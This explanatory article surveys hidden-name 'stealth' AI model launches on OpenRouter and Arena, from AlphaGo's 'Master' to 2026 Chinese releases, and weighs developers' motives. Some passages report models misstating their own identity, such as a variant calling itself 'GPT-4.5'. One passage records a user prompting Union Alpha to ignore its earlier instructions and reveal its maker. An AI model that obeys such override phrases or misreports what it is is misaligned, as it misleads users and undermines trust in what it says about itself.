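# Hidden Names for AI Models: Why Companies and Governments Withhold Them, and What It Does to Public Trust

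## What is a hidden-name AI launch?

A hidden-name launch lets outsiders use an AI model under a codename before anyone has announced its real name or developer. Usually, the model appears on a public website, people use it for free for some days and argue about where it came from, and then a company confirms that the model is its own (the reveal). OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have all tested models this way, according to *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). ByteDance, Alibaba and the Singaporean company Sea also launched models in 2026 without at first claiming them, according to *Mystery AI model Ox Alpha draws developers with free access* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

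### Models, tokens, routers and rankings

An AI model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text, and often from images and video, to reply to whatever a user gives it. What it has learned is stored in its weights, which are billions of numbers. Some companies publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. Others keep them private and sell access through an API, which lets other people's software send requests to the model and receive its answers.

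A model variant is a version of a model that differs from the others in speed, training or purpose. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, offers GLM-5.3-Flash, a faster variant called GLM-5.3-FlashX, and a version of FlashX for legal work. OpenRouter's *GLM 5.3 Flash* (2026) lists all three. Before a launch, a developer may have many more variants that outsiders never hear of, and part of the work is choosing among them.

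Models take in and produce text in tokens, and OpenRouter's *Terms of Service Enterprise* defines a token as "the basic unit of text". In English, a token is roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one. Developers usually charge by the token. They also use tokens to measure a model's context window, the amount it can take in at once. A window of one million tokens can hold several long novels.

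Hidden-name launches mostly happen on two sorts of website. One is a router, such as OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to models run by many companies so that a programmer can switch between them with one account. OpenRouter uses the label "stealth model" when the company behind a model has chosen to stay anonymous during a preview. On the listing for one such model, *Ox Alpha*, OpenRouter stressed that it only routes requests and is not the model's "developer, owner, or provider".

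The other sort is the blind-voting ranking site. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor types a request, two unlabelled models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena shows the models' names only after the vote, and votes that people cast after seeing the names do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings, much as the Elo system does in chess. The further apart two ratings are, the more often the higher-rated model should win.

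Arena's blind voting hides every model's name until the visitor votes. Arena also lets companies enter unreleased models, which appear under codenames even after the vote, so a voter who preferred one still does not know what it was.

### What an ordinary launch publishes

In an ordinary launch, the developer tells the public the model's name, who made it, what it costs, and what happens to the text users send. Many developers also publish a model card or system card, which describes the model's abilities, limits, and safety testing.

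GLM-5.3-Flash came out on 26 August 2026. Z.ai charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens and released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it with very few conditions, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*. OpenRouter's page for the model names Z.ai as the developer and shows scores from independent testers. It also lists 36 companies that can host the model because its weights are public, some at far lower prices than Z.ai's.

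Six days earlier, OpenRouter had listed the same model as Ox Alpha. The page included a description, the context window, a price of zero and a single host named "Stealth". According to the page, the provider would keep users' prompts and the model's answers but not train on them. OpenRouter's two pages give different release dates for the model, 20 August as Ox Alpha and 26 August as GLM-5.3-Flash.

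Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), defines a model as "unreleased" if its weights are not open and it is not available through a public API or service. Arena includes only publicly available models on its leaderboard, and it expects developers who offer a model through an API to publish prices and documentation.

### Three layers of secrecy

A company can hide a model's name, its own identity, or the fact that the model exists. People often use "secret" or "anonymous" for all three, though each affects the public differently.

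Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once ran on a model with a hidden name but a known developer. In February 2023 Microsoft announced that a new version of Bing ran on a "next-generation OpenAI large language model" more powerful than ChatGPT, but did not name the model. When OpenAI unveiled GPT-4 five weeks later, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using an early version of it. People had largely assumed this, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing’s AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI’s new GPT-4*. Anyone who used Bing in those weeks knew which company had made the model and could hold it to account.

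Ox Alpha's developer was hidden as well. Users could send the model work, time its answers and read its specifications, but could not tell whose computers received their text. A company that wants to hide its identity generally has to hide the product name too, since a name like GLM reveals its maker.

Claude Mythos is an example of the third layer, a model whose existence is hidden. Until 26 March 2026 Anthropic had told the public nothing about it, although a few customers were already trying it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in an unsecured data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. The company blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing a new model. It described early testing with a small group of customers as "standard practice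 across the industry". That is probably right, and it makes hidden existence the most common of the three layers, because nearly every model is hidden for some time before its developer announces it.

### Who knows what

| What the public cannot see | Developer | Platform | Government tester | Ordinary user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The name (Bing, 2023) | Knows everything | Knows which model it is running | Knows if the developer has shared the model | Knows the maker but not the model |
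| The developer (Ox Alpha, 2026) | Knows everything | Knows the provider and keeps quiet | Knows if the developer has shared the model | Knows a pseudonym and whatever use reveals |
| The existence (Claude Mythos, early 2026) | Knows everything | Has no public listing; a few early customers know | May have tested the model already | Knows nothing |

OpenRouter can hide the identities of providers and users from each other. Its *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) lets it withhold a provider's name or origin at the provider's request. OpenRouter also replaces users' identities with a scrambled identifier before passing their text on, and contractually forbids providers from working out who the users are.

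Keeping the secret also takes some work. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) describes an OpenAI trial in which error messages and message identifiers matched OpenAI's known formats. OpenRouter had a day to deal with the problem. The aim was to keep the secret long enough for a two-week trial.

The anonymous company behind a hidden-name launch is usually the model's developer, but users cannot be sure of this. OpenRouter's terms allow for a stealth provider that licensed its model from someone else rather than developing it.

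Government testers can examine AI models that customers can't. In the United States, the main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which ordinary customers don't get. The announcement did not name the unreleased models, so the public learned only that they existed.

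However, CAISI's access depends on agreements with particular companies. The May announcement named Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and referred to earlier partners. It mentioned no Chinese developer, and it gives no reason to think that CAISI knew more about Ox Alpha that August than anyone else.

### The usual sequence

A model has a working name inside the company long before it has a public one, but the name on the website seems to be new. Pony Alpha, Hunter Alpha, Elephant Alpha and Ox Alpha came from three companies (Z.ai made two of them), yet the names all follow one pattern. This suggests that they reflect OpenRouter's naming habits more than the companies' internal codenames.

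The platform then lists the model under its pseudonym. OpenRouter listed Ox Alpha on 20 August 2026 as a free reasoning model for coding and long-running tasks, with a context window of about a million tokens. Arena does the equivalent by giving the unreleased model its own anonymous label and mixing it in with other models.

People then start using the model. NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved* reported that OpenCode, a coding tool, offered Ox Alpha free for a week with almost no limits and told users that the provider could process up to 100 trillion tokens a day. Global Times put use over the week at 62 trillion tokens. If both figures are right, the week's use was less than one day of the stated capacity, though it was enough to take the model to the top of the usage charts.

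The developer gets feedback in return. On a router, this is mainly the real tasks people bring and the places where the model fails, while on Arena it is votes. Arena keeps an unreleased model running until its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, unless the developer withdraws it first. It then sends the results privately to the developer and takes the model down.

People start guessing who made a hidden-name model almost at once. Programmers compared Ox Alpha's tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), error messages and turns of phrase with those of known models. 极客公园 reported that by 24 August the most popular guess was Z.ai's GLM series, while others suspected Microsoft. The most popular guess was correct in this case, but it can be wrong. NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral* recorded users attributing Hunter Alpha to the Chinese company DeepSeek,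 but Xiaomi had made it. When asked about its maker, Hunter Alpha replied that it had information only about its name, its size and the length of its context window.

On 26 August, Z.ai revealed in a blog post that Ox Alpha had been a preview of GLM-5.3-Flash, which it had used to test the system and collect feedback. It published the model's weights the same day on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). OpenRouter kept its old page, *Ox Alpha* (2026), and added a notice that Z.ai had developed and operated the model.

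Z.ai combined the reveal with the last step, the priced launch. After that, the model had a proper name, an official price and a company that users could complain to.

The developer behind a hidden name is not always revealed. Arena adds a score to its public leaderboard only if the developer decides to release that model and the model meets Arena's conditions. If the developer drops a variant, it disappears, and the people who voted on it may never learn who made it. Other models are still unidentified, such as Crouton Alpha, a free model from an anonymous provider that went up on OpenRouter's *Stealth* page on 3 November 2026.

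A reveal connects a pseudonym to a product, but the version people tried may differ from the version on sale. Microsoft, for example, said Bing had been running "an early version" of GPT-4. Arena asks developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, but only when they want a score on the public leaderboard before the model is generally available.

### Project codenames and unnamed ingredients

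A hidden-name launch requires that the public can use the model, so many of the AI codenames in news reports don't qualify. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that Meta was working on a model codenamed Avocado and expected to release it the following spring. Readers knew the codename and the company but could not use the model. Ox Alpha was a hidden-name launch because anyone could use it while nobody outside the company knew who had made it.

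A company can also conceal which model a product is built on. Cursor, which makes a code editor, released a coding model in March 2026 under the name Composer 2. Within hours, a developer intercepted the editor's traffic and found an identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Cursor confirmed the connection, and one of its founders acknowledged that leaving it out had been a mistake. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power used to make the finished model went into the Kimi base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training.

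Composer 2 was not a hidden-name launch, because its name and owner were public from the first day. Its users did lack a fact about where the product came from, and unlike people who see a "stealth" label on a model's page, they had no sign that anything was missing.

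## Which AI models have been released under hidden names?

The best-known early case began in the last days of 2016, when an unknown player started beating top professionals at the board game Go on the Korean site Tygem. The account was called Magister, then Master, and later moved to the Chinese site Fox Go. It played about ten games a day with hardly a break, so many people suspected it was a program. Gu Li, a former world champion, offered 100,000 yuan to the first human to beat it, but nobody did.

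By 4 January 2017, Master had won 60 games against strong players and lost none. That day Demis Hassabis, the head of the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, announced that Master was a new version of AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol the previous March. Hassabis said the team had played the fast, unofficial games to check that the prototype worked as well as they hoped. The official match came in May, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, three games to none. Most later cases followed the same order: a free, anonymous trial with real users, a reveal, then a formal launch.

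With Bing's chatbot, only the model's name was hidden. Microsoft opened the preview on 7 February 2023 and used the name Prometheus for its method of combining OpenAI's model with Bing's search index. The name GPT-4 did not become public until 14 March, so journalists who wrote in February about the chatbot's strange and sometimes hostile replies could not have known they were describing GPT-4.

### Codenames on the ranking sites, 2024–2025

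In late April 2024, a model labeled gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena with no documentation. The name was a joke or a decoy, since GPT-2 was a 2019 OpenAI model far too weak to give the answers people were getting. In *My notes on gpt2-chatbot*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) found it comparable to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, and sometimes better. When he asked it about himself and about speakers at past DjangoCon programming conferences, it made up less and gave more specific details than earlier models had. He guessed it was an early "GPT-4.5" from OpenAI. He also complained that nobody could answer basic questions about it, such as how much text it could take in, and called the lack of transparency "both entertaining and infuriating".

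Anyone could pick gpt2-chatbot from a menu at first, but Arena soon took it down. About a week later two variants appeared, im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot and im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot, which visitors could find only by chance in Arena's random match-ups. The reporter for ZDNET's *Is this mystery chatbot really GPT-4.5 in disguise?* needed five rounds to find one. OpenAI had not acknowledged any of the models, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted one of the two variants' names on X without explanation.

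On 7 May Willison noted that an error message had leaked details of the platform the model was running on, linking it to OpenAI. Six days later OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and one of its researchers, William Fedus, said on X that the company had been testing a version as im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot. ZDNET reported that one of the variants had identified itself, when a user asked, as "specifically the GPT-4.5 variant", which was incorrect.

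Other developers used Arena the same way. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tested an early Grok-2 there in 2024 as "sus-column-r" and an early Grok 3 in 2025 as "chocolate", and revealed the codenames when it announced the models. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the site as "summit" for about two weeks before launching it on 7 August 2025. Arena could publish a ranking for GPT-5 on launch day because people had already voted on it under the codename.

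Google's "nano-banana" is the only case in which the hidden name became the model's public brand. It appeared on Arena in mid-August 2025 as an image editor, and people noticed how well it kept a face or an object the same from one edit to the next. Many suspected it was Google's, and some Google employees encouraged them by posting bananas on social media. On 26 August Google announced the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and included the codename in the announcement.

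By then the public had been using the nickname for two weeks, and they kept using it. Google has since said that a product manager, Naina Raisinghani, made it up from her own nicknames late one night when the team needed a name for the Arena entry. In November 2025 Google launched the model's successor as Nano Banana Pro. Most codenames disappear after the reveal, but this one survived because it was easier to say than the official name and users already connected it with a model they liked.

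### OpenRouter's stealth models in 2025

Quasar Alpha, the earliest hidden-name model on OpenRouter's list, dates from 2 April 2025, the same month in which Meta's Llama 4 caused a row over its Arena entry. Optimus Alpha followed on 10 April. According to Roo Code, the team behind the trial came up with both names, allegedly with some help from GPT-4.5 on the first, and expected determined outsiders to work out the provider anyway. On 14 April, 12 days after Quasar appeared and four days after Optimus, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, and OpenRouter said that both models had been early versions of it.

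Cypher Alpha, listed on 1 July, was the only model listed in this period under an invented company's name. OpenRouter's announcement, *New Stealth Model* (2025), presented it as a release from "Cypher Labs, a fictional provider", so the name was closer to a pseudonym than a deception.

Horizon Alpha appeared on 30 July, and Horizon Beta, an improved version, replaced it two days later. The quick replacement is a sign that the developer was still changing the model while the public used it. Both appeared in the week or so before GPT-5 came out, which suggests that OpenAI may have made them, but OpenRouter's list doesn't include a developer for either.

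From September the reveals became routine. Sonoma Sky Alpha and Sonoma Dusk Alpha appeared on 5 September, each with a context window of two million tokens. OpenRouter later added a notice to its page *Sonoma Sky Alpha* (2025) saying they had been early test versions of xAI's Grok 4 Fast. Four more launches followed before the end of the year. According to OpenRouter, Andromeda Alpha was Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2 VL, a small model for reading images and charts, and Polaris Alpha was an early GPT-5.1 that OpenAI had set to do as little step-by-step reasoning as possible. The two Sherlock models were both xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one with reasoning switched on and the other with it off. Bert-Nebulon Alpha was an early version of Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral.

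In each case the real name came out within about two weeks, as the developer put the finished product on sale. Anonymous previews had become an ordinary step before a launch for OpenAI and xAI, which both used them more than once that year.

### Chinese developers in 2026

Pony Alpha, the first hidden-name model of 2026 on OpenRouter, appeared on 6 February. Its listing advertised coding, reasoning and role-play, and a context window of 200,000 tokens. Five days later Z.ai confirmed that the model was part of its GLM-5 system, according to Telegraph India's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4 is revealed to be from Xiaomi*. The page for Pony Alpha now describes it as an early test version of GLM-5, as 极客公园 noted. The episode was fairly quiet and probably mattered most as a precedent. Within six weeks Xiaomi had done the same and drawn far more attention.

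Xiaomi, which makes smartphones and electric cars, released Hunter Alpha on OpenRouter on 11 March without naming itself as the developer. The model was listed as having one trillion parameters (the values a model learns in training) and a context window of about a million tokens. It was free, which was unusual for a model of that size. Chinese media had been predicting an April release for DeepSeek V4, with much the same specifications.

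The rumour that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's next model drew interest well beyond programmers because the Chinese start-up's cheap models had set off a worldwide fall in technology shares in early 2025. When Reuters tested Hunter Alpha, it described itself as a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025, the same cut-off that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought the way the model reasoned was "probably the strongest signal" of a link to DeepSeek, because a reasoning style reflects how a model was trained and is hard to disguise. In the Reuters report that TechCentral carried on 18 March, however, Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, said the model was probably not DeepSeek V4, citing differences in its token handling and architecture.

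Ozkul was right. On the same day, Xiaomi's AI team, MiMo, said that Hunter Alpha was an early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro, a model meant to run AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher, runs the team, according to Telegraph India, and this may explain some of the resemblance. DeepSeek released a preview of the actual V4 five weeks later, on 24 April.

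Hunter Alpha was heavily used even before Xiaomi revealed that it had made the model. By the Sunday before the reveal, it had processed more than 160 billion tokens, many of them from coding tools and agent software such as OpenClaw, TechCentral reported. By the reveal, the total had passed one trillion and the model had topped OpenRouter's usage charts, according to MiMo's own figures. OpenRouter had also listed Healer Alpha, which could take in images and sound, on the day Hunter Alpha appeared. *What Are Stealth Models?*, a blog post from the programming-tool maker GitKraken, identifies Healer Alpha as a version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Omni.

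In April, Alibaba entered its video model HappyHorse without a company name in the Video Arena run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models. HappyHorse took first place from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0. Alibaba waited a few days while the discussion grew, then confirmed that the model came from its ATH innovation team, according to 极客公园. Earlier, in October 2024, an image model codenamed red_panda topped the same firm's image ranking before the design company Recraft claimed it.

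Elephant Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 13 April. It had 100 billion parameters, a tenth as many as Hunter Alpha, and its listing emphasized good results with few tokens. It turned out to be Ling-2.6-flash, from the Inclusion AI team at Ant, the Chinese payments group. Owl Alpha, listed on 28 April and designed for long agent tasks, came from Meituan, best known for food delivery. Meituan was not identified as its maker for about two months, by far the longest delay among the models whose makers are now known.

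Through Owl Alpha, OpenRouter listed these models under its own name, next to products it does make, such as its automatic model-picker. In April 2026, for example, "by openrouter" appeared beneath a model that belonged to Meituan. Since Ox Alpha in August, OpenRouter has listed them under a separate provider called Stealth.

Union Alpha appeared on 16 September. The next day, AI前线's Chinese article *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭* collected theories that it was an unreleased Claude Opus, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, a new flagship from Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen 4.0 or Z.ai's GLM 5.4. When one user told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and state its real maker, it named ChatGPT and OpenAI. By early November OpenRouter had identified Union Alpha as Pareto, from a developer called Unbiased, which none of the theories in the article had mentioned.

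Several people had guessed OpenAI, partly because Altman had just promised a big release that week. Others guessed Z.ai because Ox Alpha had been revealed as a Z.ai model only three weeks before. Both groups were relying on which companies had recently released models under hidden names, which works badly when a newcomer does it.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, released Space Bunny Alpha on 23 September and acknowledged it as its own on 19 October, when it launched MiniMax M3.1 Flash. By then, Space Bunny had processed more than 200 trillion tokens, according to *MiniMax M3.1 Flash 上线*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Hunter Alpha had topped the charts in March with a little over one trillion. Space Bunny's trial lasted 26 days and Hunter's seven, and free access inflates such figures, but the growth is still very large.

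The most recent example is Crouton Alpha, a lightweight model for small, repeated jobs inside larger agent systems. It appeared on OpenRouter on 3 November and handled 1.04 trillion tokens within days. Its provider was still anonymous as of 8 November, according to OpenRouter's page.

### The cases side by side

"Days to reveal" is the number of days from a model's first public sighting to the day the developer or platform gave its real name. If that happened at a product launch, the count ends on the launch date.

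| Codename | Platform | First seen | Days to reveal | Developer and model | How the name came out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Master | Tygem, Fox Go | 29 Dec 2016 | 6 | DeepMind, AlphaGo | Hassabis's statement |
| None (developer known) | Bing | 7 Feb 2023 | 35 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Microsoft's confirmation at launch |
| gpt2-chatbot | Chatbot Arena | By 29 Apr 2024 | 14 | OpenAI, GPT-4o | Leaked error message after 8 days, then launch |
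| Quasar Alpha | OpenRouter | 2 Apr 2025 | 12 | OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | Launch |
| Optimus Alpha | OpenRouter | 10 Apr 2025 | 4 | OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | Launch |
| summit | Arena | Late Jul 2025 | About 14 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Launch |
| nano-banana | Arena | Mid-Aug 2025 | About 14 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Launch, after hints from staff |
| Sonoma Sky and Dusk Alpha | OpenRouter | 5 Sep 2025 | 14 | xAI, Grok 4 Fast | Launch |
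| Andromeda Alpha | OpenRouter | 21 Oct 2025 | 7 | Nvidia, Nemotron Nano 2 VL | Launch |
| Polaris Alpha | OpenRouter | 6 Nov 2025 | About 7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.1 | Launch |
| Sherlock Think and Dash Alpha | OpenRouter | 15 Nov 2025 | 4 | xAI, Grok 4.1 Fast | Launch |
| Bert-Nebulon Alpha | OpenRouter | 24 Nov 2025 | 8 | Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Launch |
| Pony Alpha | OpenRouter | 6 Feb 2026 | 5 | Z.ai, GLM-5 | Company's confirmation |
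| Hunter Alpha | OpenRouter | 11 Mar 2026 | 7 | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro | Company's statement |
| HappyHorse | Artificial Analysis Video Arena | Apr 2026 | A few | Alibaba, HappyHorse | Company's confirmation |
| Elephant Alpha | OpenRouter | 13 Apr 2026 | Date of reveal unclear | Ant, Ling-2.6-flash | Notice on the model's page |
| Owl Alpha | OpenRouter | 28 Apr 2026 | About 60 | Meituan | Identified around the end of June |
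| Ox Alpha | OpenRouter | 20 Aug 2026 | 6 | Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash | Company's blog post |
| Union Alpha | OpenRouter | 16 Sep 2026 | Under 8 weeks | Unbiased, Pareto | Notice on the model's page |
| Space Bunny Alpha | OpenRouter | 23 Sep 2026 | 26 | MiniMax, M3.1 Flash | Launch |
| Crouton Alpha | OpenRouter | 3 Nov 2026 | Still unnamed on 8 Nov | Unknown | None |

The companies using hidden names changed between 2025 and 2026. OpenAI accounts for six of the table's 21 rows, all from 2025 or earlier. The identified OpenRouter models came from three American companies and one French company in 2025, and from Chinese companies in 2026, except for Unbiased. Nearly all of these developers were already large or well known, so hidden names have not mainly been a way for unknown start-ups to get noticed. Anthropic is not in the table, though it tested Claude Mythos privately with customers before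 announcing it.

The best-known cases also moved from ranking sites to routers. Arena hosted the famous codenames of 2024, while 15 of the table's 18 entries since April 2025 are on OpenRouter. Part of the shift comes from record-keeping, because OpenRouter keeps a dated page for every model it lists, while Arena removes unreleased models after testing. Arena still accepts unreleased models under codenames, so the table is a better guide to where hidden names attract public attention than to how many models each site has tested. HappyHorse is evidence that a ranking site can still make an unnamed model famous, at least for video.

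Secrecy is usually short. Excluding Bing, whose developer was never hidden, 15 of the other 20 entries had a confirmed name within about two weeks. Developers mostly chose when to reveal themselves. Only gpt2-chatbot's maker was revealed by a leak, and OpenAI waited another six days to confirm it. The longer cases are all from 2026. Owl Alpha's developer stayed hidden for about two months, Space Bunny Alpha's for 26 days, and Union Alpha may be a third case, but three are too few to show a trend.

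These durations are also biased downwards, because they leave out models that nobody has claimed. GitKraken counted 19 stealth models on OpenRouter by about the start of September 2026 and wrote that the makers of eight had never been revealed. Eight is too high, because GitKraken's list of reveals omits Quasar, Optimus and Owl Alpha. Neither GitKraken nor OpenRouter's list names a maker for four models: Cypher Alpha, the two Horizon models and Aurora Alpha, a fast model that was listed three days after Pony Alpha. If nobody has claimed Cypher Alpha elsewhere, its maker had been secret for 16 months by early November 2026.

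GitKraken points out that a company can quietly switch off a hidden-name model that performs badly or costs too much to run, without hurting its reputation. News reports also leave gaps. Hindustan Times, for instance, did not name the models that ByteDance and Sea had launched anonymously. Any list of hidden-name launches, including this table, therefore consists mostly of models that their makers were eventually willing to acknowledge.

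## Why do companies hide a model's name?

OpenAI's first hidden-name trial on OpenRouter was OpenRouter's idea. Alex Atallah, OpenRouter's founder, said on the podcast Limitless in the summer of 2025 that OpenAI sometimes gives customers early access to its models. OpenRouter suggested listing one under another name to see how people responded "without having any bias". OpenAI agreed, and the model was listed as Quasar Alpha.

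Companies have since given other reasons, and reporters have suggested more. Many of these reasons explain a free preview better than a hidden name. A company can load-test a model, collect feedback and attract attention under its own name, so a motive explains the secrecy only if showing the name would make that goal harder to reach.

### Judgments without the brand

Companies are most open about wanting unbiased judgments. Z.ai made the same case as Atallah. In *GLM-5* (2026), its technical report on the model it had tested as Pony Alpha, it wrote that the anonymous release had let it "transcend geopolitical biases". 极客公园, an outside observer, writes that some users give a model extra chances because of the company behind it, while others refuse to try it for the same reason. When the name is hidden, both have to start by judging the code the model writes.

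This reason doesn't explain the codenames on Arena. Voting there is already blind, so a codename doesn't make the vote fairer and only changes what the visitor learns afterwards.

The reason makes more sense on a router, where users pick from a list that shows each model's maker. Even there, people often guess which model is behind the codename. By Z.ai's preliminary count, 25% of Pony Alpha's users guessed that it was Claude Sonnet 5, 20% guessed DeepSeek, 10% guessed Grok, and the remaining 45% correctly guessed GLM-5. Nearly two-thirds therefore thought the model was Chinese. Users had two clues, according to *GLM-5: China's First Public AI Company Ships a Frontier Model*, a commentary on Hugging Face. Pony Alpha identified itself as GLM under certain prompts, and it appeared just when Z.ai had said GLM-5 would come out.

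Hiding a model's name doesn't always remove users' expectations, because they may guess who made it. For a week in March 2026, many users of Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha thought they were trying DeepSeek V4. They judged it with DeepSeek's reputation in mind, which was better than Xiaomi's in AI.

### A first hearing for Chinese developers

According to 极客公园, foreign programmers know DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, but they have mostly just heard of other Chinese developers and never used their models. Its reporter thinks few of them would go out of their way to try a model under one of those developers' names, and that they are more likely to click on a free model with a mysterious codename and a long context window. The choice of platform also mattered, because programmers go to OpenRouter to choose models and compare prices, and OpenCode put Ox Alpha directly into a coding agent, where trying it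 meant switching one setting.

Z.ai wrote in *GLM-5* that revealing Pony Alpha as its model had silenced doubts about whether Chinese models could compete at the frontier. That claim is too strong, because Pony Alpha's five-day trial showed only that programmers liked a free model, and many of them had already worked out where it came from. The trial may still have led people to give Z.ai's model a chance, because people often try a model before guessing its origin.

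This motive fits the list of companies fairly well, since foreign programmers had little reason to think of Xiaomi, Meituan or Ant as makers of language models. But OpenAI used hidden names when it had the best-known brand in the business, so the motive can't explain every case. Z.ai hid a model's name again in August, six months after it said the doubts had been silenced, so either the doubts remained or it had found other reasons for anonymity.

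### Real work and heavy traffic

When OpenRouter announced Quasar Alpha in *“Stealth” model* (2025), it asked users to post feedback on the chat service Discord to help its partner improve the model. Atallah said on Limitless that people in OpenRouter's community ran their own narrow tests on Quasar, such as writing fiction, building objects in the game Minecraft, or programming in Ruby, a language many models handle badly. The tests cost OpenAI nothing, and most testers found the results impressive. OpenAI then made a second version, Optimus Alpha, and compared the feedback on the two.

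GPT-4.1 launched four days after Optimus appeared. That is very little time to change a large model, so the second round of feedback probably helped OpenAI choose between versions or confirm a choice it had already made.

Z.ai's August trial tested its machines as much as the model. The company said it served every Ox Alpha request on Chinese-made chips, its first attempt to run such a cluster under heavy traffic, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). It also said the cluster's efficiency and cost per token came close to those of mainstream Nvidia processors, but did not say which chips it used. Testing the cluster is a convincing reason to give a model away for a week, because tens of trillions of tokens of real users' work are hard to simulate in a laboratory.

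Xiaomi's only explanation, as RTHK (2026) reported it, was that Hunter Alpha was an "early internal test build". The word "internal" is odd here because anyone could use the model.

Reporters also describe a commercial purpose. 极客公园 argues that usage during the free period helps a company decide whom to sell the model to, what to charge and which abilities to invest in. Laboratory benchmarks show whether a model can solve set problems, but not whether it will stall halfway through a job in a real codebase.

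There is independent evidence that the developers were still making changes. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) compared the specifications of hidden-name models with those of the products they became. Ox Alpha had a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, while GLM-5.3-Flash had 1,310,720. Polaris Alpha had 262,144, while GPT-5.1 had 400,000. Either the developers had not finalized the settings or they chose to hold something back in the preview.

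None of this testing requires a hidden name, but hiding the name matters when a test goes badly. A free preview labelled "Z.ai" would have put the same load on the same chips, although perhaps with fewer foreign users.

### Protection if the model disappoints

Serafim Batzoglou, a researcher who tried Ox Alpha on a test of abstract reasoning, needed 551 calls to get 87 usable results. Many replies were empty and others were errors, and he couldn't tell whether the model or OpenRouter's connection to it was at fault. Ox Alpha finished behind GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a separate early trial, it passed about eight of ten software tasks, which caused some excitement, but its score fell to about 63% on a larger set. 极客公园 reported these results two days before the reveal, while the poor scores were still officially tied only to a codename.

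A company may hide a model's name to protect its reputation. Neither Z.ai nor Xiaomi gave this reason in the statements that news outlets carried, which is unsurprising, since giving it would mean admitting they thought the model might fail. The evidence for this motive comes from the platforms' rules. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Chatbot Arena, set out a policy on anonymous testing in March 2024, and the current version still lets a developer withdraw an unreleased model before its rating settles. If the model is already public, Arena says the developer can't pause or end the test once it begins, and Arena will publish the score. A company can therefore keep a bad result private if it tests under a codename before launch, but not if it tests afterwards.

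Arena, then called LMArena, wrote that codenames help companies "experiment and learn about what to release publicly". Critics say the same freedom lets companies try many versions and publish only the best score, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that helping developers find their best model "is a good thing". The two sides disagree about the effect on the rankings, but both accept that developers use the tests to decide what the public will see.

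Hindustan Times similarly suggested that companies launch models on routers without saying they made them so that they can experiment more freely.

Unclaimed models fit this motive too. Xi counted 20 hidden-name releases by nine companies in 2025 and 2026, and one of the models had stayed anonymous for more than eight months, far too long for an ordinary preview. Its maker may have been disappointed with it, or may have moved on to a better model and seen no point in claiming the old one, but outsiders can't tell which.

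A codename protects a company less than it seems to, though. Xi's measurements pointed to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 line only three days after Ox Alpha appeared. If the model had failed, people would already have been linking it to Z.ai, and the company could only have declined to confirm the rumour.

### Users' text

Hidden-name previews also give companies a lot of text from real users. OpenRouter warned Quasar's users that it would log every prompt and answer so that it and the lab could see how people used the model and where it needed work. Arena gives developers people's conversations with their unreleased models to help improve the models, after using software to remove personal details. In 2024 LMSYS said developers would get samples of up to 20% of the votes. Arena's current policy gives no figure.

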